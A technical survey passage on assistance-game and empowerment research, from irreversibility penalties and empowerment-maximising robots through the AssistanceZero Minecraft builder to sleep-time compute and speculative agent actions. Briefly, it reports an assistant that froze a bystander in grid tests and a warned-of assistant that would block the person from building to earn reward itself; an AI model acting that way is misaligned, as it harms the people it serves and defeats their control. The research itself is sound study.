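A strict rule against irreversible steps would also forbid useful work such as making a pie crust, which can't be turned back into flour. The robot can make a crust early because the loss is only 3 if the crust is wasted. A workable limit therefore has to depend on how much would be lost if Alice doesn't want the result, and on who would bear that loss.

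Designers could instead penalize the robot for becoming more capable, as AUP does. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli tried a version that penalized only gains in ability and rewarded losses. It behaved exactly like AUP in both grid worlds, so we can't tell from those tests which penalty is safer. Either penalty could discourage preparation, because finishing a crust and copying a key both increase what the robot can do next. Some designs avoid this conflict by having the robot protect the person's ability to reach her goals instead of its own.

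## Helping without guessing the goal

A robot that values its own ability to carry out later tasks has a reason to collect Alice's keys and passwords. Several research groups have instead tried to build robots that increase what the person can do. Such a robot never estimates θ. It makes many outcomes possible and lets her choose among them.

The usual measure of what a person can do is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the greatest amount of information her actions can carry about later states of the world. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, write the empowerment of a state s as

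E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), where I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s).

A stands for the person's next few actions, S′ for the state they lead to, and H for entropy in bits. The maximum runs over all the ways she could randomise her actions. The first term is large if she can end up in many different states. The second term subtracts the randomness that would remain in S′ if we knew her actions.

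### Counting open doors

Suppose Alice stands in a hall with three doors. On her next move she can try a door or stay put, and if she tries a closed door she stays in the hall. If one door is open, she can end up in the hall or in the room behind that door. Choosing each half the time gives H(S′) = 1 bit. Her action fully determines where she ends up, so H(S′ | A) = 0 and her empowerment is 1 bit. If all three doors are open, she can reach four places, and her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

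In a predictable world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states she can reach. If two of the three doors opened into the same room, her empowerment would be log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Du and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can open four doors. It leaves one closed because the person wouldn't fit through it, and another because it leads to the same place as a door already open.

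Chance doesn't add to empowerment. If each door took Alice to one of the three rooms at random, she could still end up in four places. But she would control only whether she left the hall, so her empowerment would be 1 bit again.

### Heavy blocks and a lunar lander

In AvE (assistance via empowerment), Du and colleagues train a robot on an ordinary reward plus a weighted term for the person's empowerment. Computing empowerment exactly is too slow except in small worlds, so they approximate it.

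In the first test, a simulated person on a grid headed for a goal square while a robot moved blocks that were too heavy for her. The robot couldn't see the goal. It estimated her empowerment by simulating 1,000 random sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of different end states. For comparison, a goal-inference robot kept a probability for each square on a list of candidate goals. The table gives her success rate over 100 trials and her average number of steps when she succeeded.

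| Robot | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| infers the goal, short list that includes it | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| infers the goal, short list that omits it | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| infers the goal, every square listed | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| raises empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |

With a short and correct list, inferring the goal was better because it was equally reliable and faster. It failed when the robot put a block on the goal by mistake. The person then waited beside the block, the robot learned nothing more, and the trial ran out of time. This failure comes partly from the robot's model of the person. Someone who stops next to a block probably wants the square under it, and a robot whose model included this could have moved the block away.

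The second test used Lunar Lander, a game in which a player fires three thrusters to land between two flags. A software copilot could change the player's commands. It had a record of the player's last 20 inputs but no information about where the flags were. To estimate empowerment, it simulated ten random flights from the current position and measured how widely their end points varied.

Twenty people played 50 rounds with this copilot and 50 with one trained without the empowerment term. They landed successfully in 33% of rounds with the empowerment copilot and 17% with the other. The empowerment copilot had learned to slow and steady the craft, which made it easier to steer. Players rated it significantly higher for making parts of the task easier. They also tended to feel more in control, but this difference was not significant after a correction for the number of questions.

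In the published reviews of *AvE* (2020) from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, one referee asked whether the estimate rewards the copilot for preventing a landing, since flights that start close to the ground all end in nearly the same place. The same referee pointed out that the estimate counts variation caused by chance as if it were control. A robotic wheelchair using it might prefer jaywalking to a pedestrian crossing, because jaywalking has many possible outcomes and the crossing has one. The exact definition avoids this error by subtracting H(S′ | A, s).

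The referee also noted that the copilot's training reward included landing at the flags. With 20 of the player's inputs in memory, the copilot could learn to infer where she was heading, so this test did not separate the effect of empowerment from that of goal inference. After the authors replied, the referee considered most of these questions answered.

### Rewarding a robot for the difference a person makes

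Random simulations become less useful as the world gets larger, so Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced them with a learned estimate. They also had the robot maximise "effective empowerment", which is the information that a person's actions carry when she behaves as she actually does, instead of the most they could carry. Suppose all three doors are open, and Alice takes the first 70% of the time and chooses each of the other two, or staying, 10% of the time. Her effective empowerment is then 1.36 bits, though her empowerment is still 2 bits. If she always takes the first door, her effective empowerment is zero.

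The method learns from records of the person and the robot acting together. It represents each situation and each later state as a list of numbers, and trains these lists to match when the later state really did follow. One set of lists takes the person's action into account and another leaves it out. The robot's reward is the difference between the two predictions:

log P(later state | state, person's action) − log P(later state | state).

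If Alice's move to the left raises the probability of a later state from 0.2 to 0.8, the robot receives a reward of log₂(0.8/0.2) = 2 bits when that state occurs. The robot learns to maximise the discounted sum of these rewards, so it can give up some of her influence now to give her more later. A version limited to the current step performed much worse.

Myers and colleagues also derived a link between empowerment and what the person wants. If J is her average reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and E is her effective empowerment calculated with natural logarithms, their theorem states that

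√E ≤ (β/e) · J.

Here β is the Boltzmann parameter that sets how reliably she picks the better action, and e is about 2.718. Increasing E therefore raises a lower limit on J. With β = 2, raising E from 0.1 to 0.4 doubles that limit from 0.43 to 0.86. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- Every way of spreading reward over the states of the world is equally likely.
- Every state stays reachable, given enough time.
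- The person is Boltzmann-rational and takes the robot's behaviour into account.
- The robot looks far enough ahead, with γ close to 1.

The first assumption leaves out what we usually know about people. For example, Alice is more likely to want a cherry pie than a sardine one. Myers and colleagues say that other distributions would need a correction favouring the states people are more likely to want. The second assumption excludes permanent choices, such as baking the pie.

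The proof has two steps. The first is to argue that, in the long run, later states reveal no more about a person's actions than her reward function does. The second is to argue that her actions can carry much information about her reward function only if she gets a high reward from them.

The second step has a gap. Myers and colleagues first show that this information is at most (β/e)² if the values of her actions lie between 0 and 1. They then multiply this limit by the square of her average value, but don't show that the resulting smaller limit holds. Suppose Alice is equally likely to want either of two rooms, the one she wants is worth 1 to her and the other 0, and β is 1. She picks the room she wants 73% of the time. Her choice carries 0.111 units of information about what she wants, but the smaller limit is 0.072. This example doesn't refute the theorem, which covers long-run behavior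 rather than a single choice, but it shows that the proof needs another argument here.

In experiments on the block-moving grid, the new method learned more slowly than AvE with two blocks but reached a similar reward. With more blocks, it did significantly better, while AvE did worse than a robot that moved at random. Myers and colleagues then tested the method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate human players played the person's role.

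| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The reward-inference robot did about as well as one moving at random in two kitchens and much worse in the third. The scores show that the new method helps a simulated cook, but because the reward-inference robot did so poorly, they provide little evidence of how the new method compares with a good method for inferring goals.

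In the ring-shaped kitchen, the robot learned to wait until its partner put an onion in an empty pot and then add another. It ignored a second pot nearby that was almost full, because it was rewarded for increasing the effect of its partner's actions.

### A coding assistant that stops at a decision

Language models that complete code often write a long suggestion that starts well and then makes a wrong assumption. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) trains an assistant to write only the predictable part and leave the next decision to the programmer. Typing that is easy to predict carries little information about the program, so the assistant may as well do it for her.

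The training data are finished programs, cut off at random points. A language model estimates the probability of each next token (a word or piece of a word), and the method keeps the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6. Multiplying them one at a time gives totals of 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.51. With a threshold of 0.8, which Ellis and colleagues used in their simulated tests, the assistant learns to write three tokens and stop.

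In a test on 554 programming problems, a larger language model took the programmer's place. When an assistant based on Llama-3.1-8B had this training, the pair solved 17.6% of the problems, compared with 7.0% for the best alternative, an assistant that had learned to write the next 20 tokens. Assistants based on two other models also did better with this training. But the simulated programmer could not edit code it had already accepted, so a wrong suggestion was harder to recover from than in a real editor. This favours an assistant that stops early.

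In a double-blind study, 18 people solved a programming problem with the trained assistant and with an untrained one limited to 20 tokens. After a pilot study, Ellis and colleagues lowered the threshold to about 6%, so the assistant could continue through less predictable text.

| | Trained to stop | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
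| share accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Most participants (78%) said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more than the untrained one. On average, each person accepted about 17 suggestions from the trained assistant and 21 from the untrained one, so most people preferred the assistant that contributed less text. These measures don't show whether the trained assistant helped them solve the problem faster.

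This assistant most resembles the robot that makes the crust and stops before the filling. It has no reward function to estimate, but it predicts what the programmer will type, so it can identify the work she is likely to need. The original definition of empowerment doesn't account for that likelihood.

### Twelve ingredients Alice doesn't want

The pie example shows why that matters. The three fruits are already on the counter, and Alice will be home in two hours. In that time the robot can make the crust or fetch twelve other ingredients from the cellar, including sardines and mustard. On her first move, Alice can do nothing, or she can put any one ingredient in a bowl or in the crust, if the robot has made it. As before, the right pie is worth 10 to her, minus 1 for each hour she waits at home.

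| What the robot does | Outcomes open to Alice | Empowerment | Value of the pie |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 4 | 2.00 bits | 7 |
| makes the crust | 7 | 2.81 bits | 9 |
| fetches the other ingredients | 16 | 4.00 bits | 7 |

A robot that maximises Alice's empowerment fetches the ingredients. This doubles her empowerment score, but the pie is no better and isn't ready any sooner. If the robot looked far enough ahead, it would lose even its preference for fetching the ingredients, because given enough time Alice could fetch everything and make the crust herself.

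Effective empowerment does better if the robot has watched Alice cook. She never uses the sardines, so they add nothing. If she finds no crust, she always spends two hours making one before she chooses a fruit, and that predictable work adds no information. Her choice among three equally likely fruits adds 1.58 bits. With a discount factor of 0.9 per hour, that falls to 1.28 bits if she has to make the crust first but stays at 1.58 if the robot has already made it, so the robot makes the crust.

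But neither measure gives the robot a reason to finish the pie. Suppose Alice says "cherry" and sits down. While the fruit and the crust are on the counter, she can still have any of three pies. Baking the cherry pie removes that choice, so it lowers her empowerment. An assistance policy would bake it, because the robot is rewarded for making the pie Alice wants and knows from her answer which one that is. Myers and colleagues give a more serious example. A couple who have a child will have fewer choices of holiday, but a robot should not try to stop them from having a child for that reason.

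The experiments above relied on something besides empowerment to get the task finished. The simulated person walked to her own goal, the programmer made her own decisions, and the lunar lander's copilot got an ordinary reward for landing. Empowerment therefore suits a robot that does the preparation for someone who wants to do the rest herself.

Raising empowerment also suits a robot whose list of goals may be wrong. If Alice wants rhubarb, a robot that considered only three other fillings has not prepared for it, while the robot that emptied the cellar may have put it on the counter. Du and colleagues suggest combining goal inference with raising empowerment. When their goal-inference robot had blocked the goal, switching to raising empowerment would have made it move the block away.

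### The other person in the kitchen

If Alice shares her kitchen, fifteen ingredients on the counter may leave her flatmate nowhere to cook. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem on small grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that moves boxes for the user. The researchers trained the assistant either to raise the user's effective empowerment or to infer and serve her goal. They then compared the bystander's effective empowerment with its level when the assistant acted at random. The table shows how often it was lower with the trained assistant, in 100 randomly generated layouts for each set of abilities.

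| What the assistant can do | Raises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| move any box | 31% | 58% |
| move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two aims made a significant difference only for the assistants in the last two rows. The assistant that inferred the goal often froze the bystander when she moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated her movements as noise in its evidence about what the user wanted. The empowerment assistant had less reason to freeze her because its estimates were already based on her moving at random.

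Some of the losses were failures to help. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner where the user's goal never appeared, so the assistant had no reason to move the box. An assistant acting at random may free her by accident, in which case the measure counts leaving her there as a loss. In another layout, an assistant that could only push boxes stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode.

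Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts, an assistant serving only the user had reduced the bystander's empowerment. The joint reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached her own goals significantly less often. They gave both people equal weight, and they say there is no objective way to decide whose empowerment should count for more. The joint reward also requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take, which may be unrealistic when there are many bystanders.

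## A Minecraft builder with too many possible goals to list

An assistant that estimates θ usually needs a list of the person's possible goals, unlike a robot that raises her empowerment. The lists so far have been short: eight dishes, three bites of food, 226 folders. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistant that helps a person build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players add and remove cube-shaped blocks. The goal is a house plan that only the person can see, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans.

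### Why exact planning fails

Bayes' rule requires updating one probability for every possible θ. This is easy with 226 folders. With 10⁴⁰⁰ houses, a computer that had updated a billion billion probabilities per second since the Big Bang would have updated fewer than 10³⁶ by now. Averaging over goals has the same problem, because it needs a separate score Q_g for every house.

Even if there were only a short list of possible houses, there would be too many possible futures to consider. The game has over 20,000 actions, because a player can place any type of block at any location. Only a small fraction of these are possible at any moment, but if each of the two players has 100 possible actions at each step, there are 10⁴⁰ possible sequences after ten steps, and a game can last 1,500 steps.

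### Predicting the house block by block

The game takes place in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, where each location holds one of ten block types, including air. θ is the finished house, specified as the correct block type for every location. Both players receive the same reward, 1 for each correct placement or removal and −1 for each wrong one.

Each action changes only one location, so the assistant can calculate its expected reward from the probabilities for that location alone. A neural network therefore predicts how likely each of the ten types is at each of the 1,100 locations. A computer can easily handle the resulting 11,000 probabilities.

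Separate probabilities for each block don't capture how blocks go together. For example, if one block of a wall is stone, the others probably are too. The network can compensate because it uses the history of the game to make new predictions after every move. When the person places one stone block, the predicted probability of stone can rise along the whole wall.

The network also predicts the person's next action and the total reward still to come, and it suggests promising actions for the assistant.

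### Searching through the person's possible replies

AssistanceZero, the algorithm that trains the assistant, extends AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. AlphaZero chooses moves by tree search: it simulates many sequences of moves and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. To do this, it must know what each move leads to and what the result is worth. An assistant knows neither, since the next state depends on what the person does and the reward depends on a plan it can't see. Laidlaw and colleagues use the network's predictions instead. Each simulation has four steps:

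1. Starting from the history h of the game so far, the search picks the assistant's action a with the highest value of Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)). Q is the action's average result in earlier simulations, π is the network's initial preference for it, N counts earlier tries, and c sets how much the search explores. The second term favours actions that the search has rarely tried.
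2. It draws an action for the person from the network's predictions.
3. It adds both actions to the history and estimates their reward from the predicted block types.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history it has not seen before. The network estimates the reward still to come from there, and the search uses this estimate to update Q for every action along the way.

The assistant runs 100 simulations per move in training. When it plays with people, it runs 20, about as many as the researchers' graphics card could run in real time. It then favours the action that the search tried most often.

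Future feedback enters the plan in the third step. After the search simulates an action by the person, the network predicts the house again as if she had really taken it, so the simulated assistant can respond to what her action revealed. Unlike averaging over goals, this search counts only the information that her likely next moves would reveal.

The algorithm calculates the reward for the person's simulated block using the predictions made after she places it, because her choice is evidence that the block belongs there. It can use the earlier predictions for the assistant's block, because the assistant can't see the plan and its choice therefore gives no evidence of what the plan is.

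During training, the algorithm alternates between playing games and adjusting the network. It moves the network's block predictions towards the actual house, its predictions of the person's actions towards what the simulated person did, and its suggested actions towards those that ranked highest in the search. The network's memory layers were essential. In a smaller test, the assistant built 25% of the house, but a version without those layers made no net progress.

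### A simulated person to practise with

The assistant had to train with a partner for millions of steps, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated people. Some had learned only to maximise reward. Others imitated five real players, using 18 recorded games. A third group used piKL, a tree search for reward that starts from the imitation model's predictions. The table shows one example of each type, with its error in predicting the actions of real people building alone.

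| Simulated person | Prediction error | House built after 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| maximises reward (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| imitates recorded players | 1.89 | 9% | 71% |
| imitates and searches (piKL) | 1.98 | 26% | 91% |
| real people | – | 25% | 95% |

The reward maximiser built far too fast and predicted people badly. The imitator predicted them best but built too slowly, probably because its small errors accumulated. The piKL model came close to people on both measures. Assistants trained with reward maximisers did worst when the researchers paired them with other simulated people, so the choice of model matters. The researchers used the piKL model to train the assistant for later tests.

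### Comparisons with trial and error and with imitation

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard form of model-free reinforcement learning, makes actions more likely if they have led to more reward than expected. It does not search ahead or learn to predict the person. Laidlaw and colleagues tested PPO and AssistanceZero on 1,000 games with unfamiliar houses, using an imitation model in place of a person.

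| Assistant | House completed | Person's placements and removals | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

PPO could build a house when it was given the plan. When the plan was hidden, it learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early placements and removals were wrong and the clearest pattern in the rewards was that changing blocks lost points. The reward was also noisy, since even a sensible guess sometimes loses a point and the shared reward varies with what the person does. PPO had to learn both to predict the house and to act on its predictions from this signal, whereas AssistanceZero learns the predictions separately.

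The best version of PPO received reward only for the blocks it placed itself, with extra encouragement to place the right types. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward no longer matches the assistance game and could be dangerous, since an assistant could earn more reward by stopping the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

AssistanceZero did just as well when the researchers turned off the search after training and used only the network's suggested actions. The search therefore matters mainly in training, when the network learns to choose the actions the search would have chosen. Extra computation during play doesn't explain AssistanceZero's advantage over PPO.

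The next comparison was with assistants trained by imitation. A "pretrained" assistant learned to predict a builder's actions from 10,000 simulated games in which the plan was hidden. It acted mostly when it was confident about what the person would do next. A "fine-tuned" version was trained further on recordings of a human expert helping other players. The simulated person in this comparison was the piKL model, which finishes more of the house than the earlier one.

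| Assistant | House completed | Person's placements and removals | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the simulated person 66 actions, or 27%, while the imitators saved four or five. The fine-tuned assistant learned from only nine recorded games of expert help, though the researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings. AssistanceZero practised for about eight million steps. The result shows that practice with a simulated person can make up for a lack of recordings, but an imitator trained on thousands of expert games might do much better.

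### Sixteen people build a house

Each of 16 participants was then assigned a different house and built it five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying order. They saw the house as a transparent blueprint, which no assistant could see, and didn't know which assistant they were playing with.

People had to place and remove significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. The expert couldn't see the blueprint either, so missing information about the house doesn't explain why AssistanceZero scored lower than the expert.

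### Digging before the walls are known

Laidlaw and colleagues published videos of the assistant helping a person in three ways. In one, the person marks the outline of the foundation and the assistant digs out the ground inside it. In another, the assistant watches her start the roof, then continues building it while she works elsewhere. In the third, the assistant has built the stone walls one block too high. She removes one of the extra blocks, and the assistant helps her remove the rest.

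Digging the foundation is most like making Alice's pie crust. Suppose a location now holds earth, and the network gives probabilities of 0.4 for stone, 0.3 for wood, 0.2 for air and 0.1 for earth. Removing the earth is right in the first three cases, so its expected reward is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Placing stone in the hole would be right with probability 0.4 and wrong with probability 0.6, so its expected reward is −0.2. The assistant should dig now and leave the hole empty until it knows more.

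The rule from the pie example also shows how sure the assistant must be before it acts. Training used a discount factor of 0.95 per step, so a point earned 20 steps later counts for only 0.36. A correct removal now is therefore worth 0.64 more than the same removal 20 steps later. A wrong removal loses a point now, and if someone repairs the damage 20 steps later, the regained point counts for 0.36, leaving a net loss of 0.64. Ignoring the turn that a repair takes, early work is therefore worthwhile if it is more likely right than wrong. This would explain why the assistant waits for the outline, since before then most of the ground will probably stay as it is.

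The low threshold depends on the game, where either player can undo any mistake with an action or two and the materials are unlimited. The assistant made such a mistake when it built the walls one block too high, and it then learned from the correction. Several participants were impressed that it removed multiple wrong blocks after they had removed only one or two.

None of the experiments separately measures the gain from acting early. The videos are selected examples, and the 26% that the assistant built includes work it did late in the game, when much of the house's design was already clear. A direct test would compare this assistant with one that used the same predictions but waited until it was about 90% sure of each block. The pretrained assistant was cautious in this way and built only 2.3%, but it was also trained differently, so caution may explain only part of the difference.

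### Learning a shared code, with a guarantee

The Minecraft results come with no guarantee for other tasks. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for a simpler kind of assistance that repeats over many rounds. In each round, the person sees her current θ and acts. The assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The assistant learns the size of the reward but never sees θ.

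Suppose Alice has a remote control with three unlabelled buttons. Each evening she wants one of ten suppers, and the robot can cook one of four menus, each of which suits some of the suppers. They have to agree on a code that specifies which button she presses for each supper and which menu the robot cooks for each button. There are 3¹⁰ · 4³, or about 3.8 million, such codes. With twenty suppers there are over 200 billion.

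Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by "assistance regret":

regret = α · (total reward of the best fixed code in hindsight) − (total reward actually earned).

With α = 1, the pair would have to do as well as the best code. The researchers' algorithms reach α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If the best code would have earned 0.9 per evening, Alice and the robot are guaranteed to average at least about 0.57 in the long run. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their total shortfall below that guarantee grows no faster than T^(3/4) over T rounds, so halving the average shortfall may take 16 times as many rounds. If the two agree beforehand on how to spell out a new code through a series of button presses, the total shortfall grows like √T, and halving the average takes four times as many rounds.

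Alice can press the best button once she knows what each one does, so the planner only has to choose the robot's three menus, which keeps the calculation manageable. Each extra menu helps less if the others already suit most of her suppers, and fast approximate methods exist for problems with diminishing returns like this. The factor of 0.63 comes from how hard it is to choose a limited number of sets that together cover as many items as possible. The researchers prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better factor unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This is a worst-case limit, and many real tasks may be easier.

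The robot learns the code by recording, separately for each button, which menus have worked. Alice runs an algorithm that plans for both of them and rarely changes the code, because the robot has to catch up after each change. The guarantee therefore holds only if Alice also follows an algorithm, which real people don't do. It also assumes that the sequence of suppers she will want is fixed in advance. If an adversary could choose each night's θ after seeing the history, any pair of learners in one simple game with three preferences and two signals would fall short of the best code by an average of at least 1/6 per round.

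In this model, the robot always acts after Alice presses a button, so it can't make a crust beforehand. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave longer interactions under one preference as an open problem.

### When one block is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a turn-taking task in which a single action can reveal the goal. A person and a robot build one of two shapes from four blocks. The person goes first, but her first block doesn't show which shape she wants. Both shapes need one block on top of the first block and one beside it, so the robot can usefully add either before it knows her goal.

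Suppose it adds the one on top. One shape, which we can call "wide", now needs both remaining blocks at the side. The other, "tall", needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1. What happens next depends on what the person and the robot assume about each other. The paper builds up these assumptions in four steps:

- A solitary person builds as if the robot weren't there.
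- A literal robot assumes that she is a solitary person and updates its belief by Bayes' rule.
- A teaching person assumes that the robot is literal and chooses the block that will lead it to respond best.
- A pragmatic robot assumes that she is a teaching person.

Suppose the person wants the wide shape, and the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 that she does. She places a block at the side. Someone building alone would always do this for the wide shape and half the time for the tall one, so the literal robot raises its probability for wide to only 0.33. It then puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have been certain that she wanted the tall shape. When the robot's starting probability for wide is below 1/3, she can do nothing to get the wide shape, so the paper calls the literal robot incorrigible, meaning that the person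 can't correct it.

The teaching person takes the robot's reply into account. Suppose she expects a literal robot that is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, so that it sometimes picks the worse block. Her two options then have these expected rewards:

| She wants | Her block at the side | Her block on top |
|---|---|---|
| wide | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| tall | 1.32 | 1.76 |

If she were building the tall shape alone, she could put her block either on top or at the side. Now she has a reason to put it on top, so a block at the side signals that she wants the wide shape. The pragmatic robot follows this reasoning, adds its own block at the side, and completes the shape she wants.

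Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that these two strategies are the best possible for the whole task if each goal has signalling actions that the person would choose only for that goal, and if signalling has no downside for her. Like averaging over goals, their method assumes that the goal will be known after the current step. That assumption is correct in this class of tasks, provided both players are perfectly rational.

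A less reliable person gives a weaker signal. In the example above, if her own β is 5, a block at the side raises the pragmatic robot's probability for wide from 0.2 to 0.71. If her β is 2, the probability rises only to 0.42, and the robot still builds the wrong shape. The researchers checked their results by calculation and did not test them with people, who may not reason like the teaching person.

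The time needed to compute the strategies grows only in proportion to the number of goals. But each goal needs at least one action of its own, so the method can't handle more goals than the person has actions. In the Minecraft game, she has over 20,000 actions for more than 10⁴⁰⁰ houses, so the assistant couldn't learn from a single block which house she wants. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave it to future work to handle tasks in which each action only narrows down the goal.

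## Language models that work before the question arrives

The Minecraft assistant could dig a foundation before it knew what the walls would be made of. Assistants built on large language models could often start early too, because a company's handbook or code usually exists long before anyone asks about it. But a chatbot normally begins to reason only when the question arrives, so the person has to wait.

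Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, had language models prepare during this idle time. They split a request into a context c, such as a document, and a question q. Ordinarily, a model reads both together and reasons for up to B tokens before it gives an answer a, which they write as T_B(q, c) → a. Their procedure has two stages:

S(c) → c′, and later T_b(q, c′) → a, with b much smaller than B.

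In the first stage, the model follows a prompt to draw conclusions from c that could be useful later and write them into a new version, c′. In the second, the model answers the question using c′, which takes less reasoning because the model did some of it in the first stage.

In one of the test problems, two players take turns removing one or four coins from a stack, and whoever takes the last coin wins. The question, which comes later, is for how many stack sizes up to 2,024 coins the second player can force a win. Before seeing the question, a model can work out that the second player wins whenever the number of coins leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 5. Most questions about who wins this game will need that result, just as every pie Alice might want needs a crust.

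### What preparation saves

Lin and colleagues split existing maths problems in two and held back the final question. They used 7,500 school-level word problems and 60 problems from AIME, an American maths competition. Models that prepared before the question arrived needed about a fifth as many tokens afterwards to reach the same accuracy. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on the word problems and 18% on the competition problems, with a similar amount of reasoning after the question arrived.

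Preparation helped more on word problems whose questions were more predictable. The researchers found this by sorting the problems into five groups by predictability, which they measured as the probability that another language model assigned to the question after reading the context.

On the word problems, preparation slightly hurt the performance of models with a large budget for answering. Lin and colleagues suspect that the prepared notes contained distracting material. Alice's robot can throw away a crust she doesn't want, but unused notes remain in the model's context while it answers. Five sets of notes also generally worked better than ten.

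The pattern was similar when an agent explored a codebase before it received a request for a new feature. With a small budget for the request itself, preparation cut the tokens needed by a factor of up to about 1.5. With a large budget, the unprepared agent did better, and the prepared one tended to change too many files. The score measured only how closely the list of changed files matched the list in the real solution, so it doesn't show whether the new code worked.

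### One preparation, several questions

Preparation can increase the total amount of computation, so its cost matters. Lin and colleagues assume that a token produced while someone is waiting costs ten times as much as one produced in idle time, because fast service is expensive. Suppose a question about a handbook takes 1,000 tokens of reasoning without preparation and 200 with it, and the preparation takes 20,000 tokens. In units of one idle-time token, the costs are:

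| Questions about the handbook | Without preparation | With preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 22,000 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 26,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 40,000 |

Preparation saves money from the third question on. With ten questions, it cuts the average cost by a factor of 2.5, which matches the largest saving Lin and colleagues measured with ten questions per context.

If the notes help with a share r of n questions and save 8,000 on each of those, preparation saves money when 8,000 · r · n is more than 20,000. With ten questions, r has to be above a quarter. People who care more about waiting than about cost may want the preparation even for a single question, since the answer then needs 200 tokens instead of 1,000.

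### Starting on a guess

An agent, meaning a language model that acts through other programs, also has idle time in the middle of a job. It may be waiting for a search result, a test run or a customer's reply. Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Actions*, use this time to guess the reply and start on whatever would come next. Their method works as follows:

1. While the real reply is pending, a fast model makes several guesses at it.
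2. For each guess, the system works out the next call to another program and launches it.
3. When the real reply arrives, the system works out the call it needs. If that call is already running, the system keeps it. Otherwise it discards the early calls and continues as usual.

This method makes a separate start for each likely answer, like a robot that begins an apple pie and a cherry pie at once instead of making a crust that suits any filling. The robot would waste a lot of food, but software may waste only some computation on an unwanted start. If the unwanted start has no other effect, then apart from the extra computation, starting early is never worse than waiting and sometimes better.

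If all calls take equally long, guessing takes no time, and one of the guesses is right with probability p, the method saves a fraction p/(1 + p) of the total time. It does not guess again during a call it started early, so even perfect guesses only make the calls run in pairs, which limits the saving to one half.

In chess games between language models, one of the three guesses for each move was right 54.7% of the time. The formula predicts a time saving of 35% at that hit rate, but the measured saving was 19.5%. Guessing takes time, and a correct guess saves little if the next move needs little thought. In a simulated shop, the system guessed what a customer would ask while she was still typing, and correctly predicted between 22% and 38% of the calls. That test did not measure time.

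Coding agents need a different approach because a few slow calls account for most of their waiting. In *AOSpec*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that 17% of calls in a set of command-line tasks took at least a second and accounted for 97% of the time spent on tools. A system that correctly guessed all the other calls would have a hit rate of 83% but hide only 3% of that time.

AOSpec starts slow calls several steps ahead, each in an isolated copy of the agent's files. It keeps the result only if the agent later issues exactly the same command and its real files still match the state from which the copy started. In replays of recorded sessions, AOSpec cut the average time by 11.8% to 32.5%, and it saved more with models that produce text faster. The method of Ye and colleagues saved almost nothing on the same kind of task, because it overlaps a test run that lasts minutes with only a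 few seconds of text generation. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also runs early calls in isolated copies, and reports speedups of 1.31× on 100 code-repair tasks and 1.35× on 28 command-line tasks.

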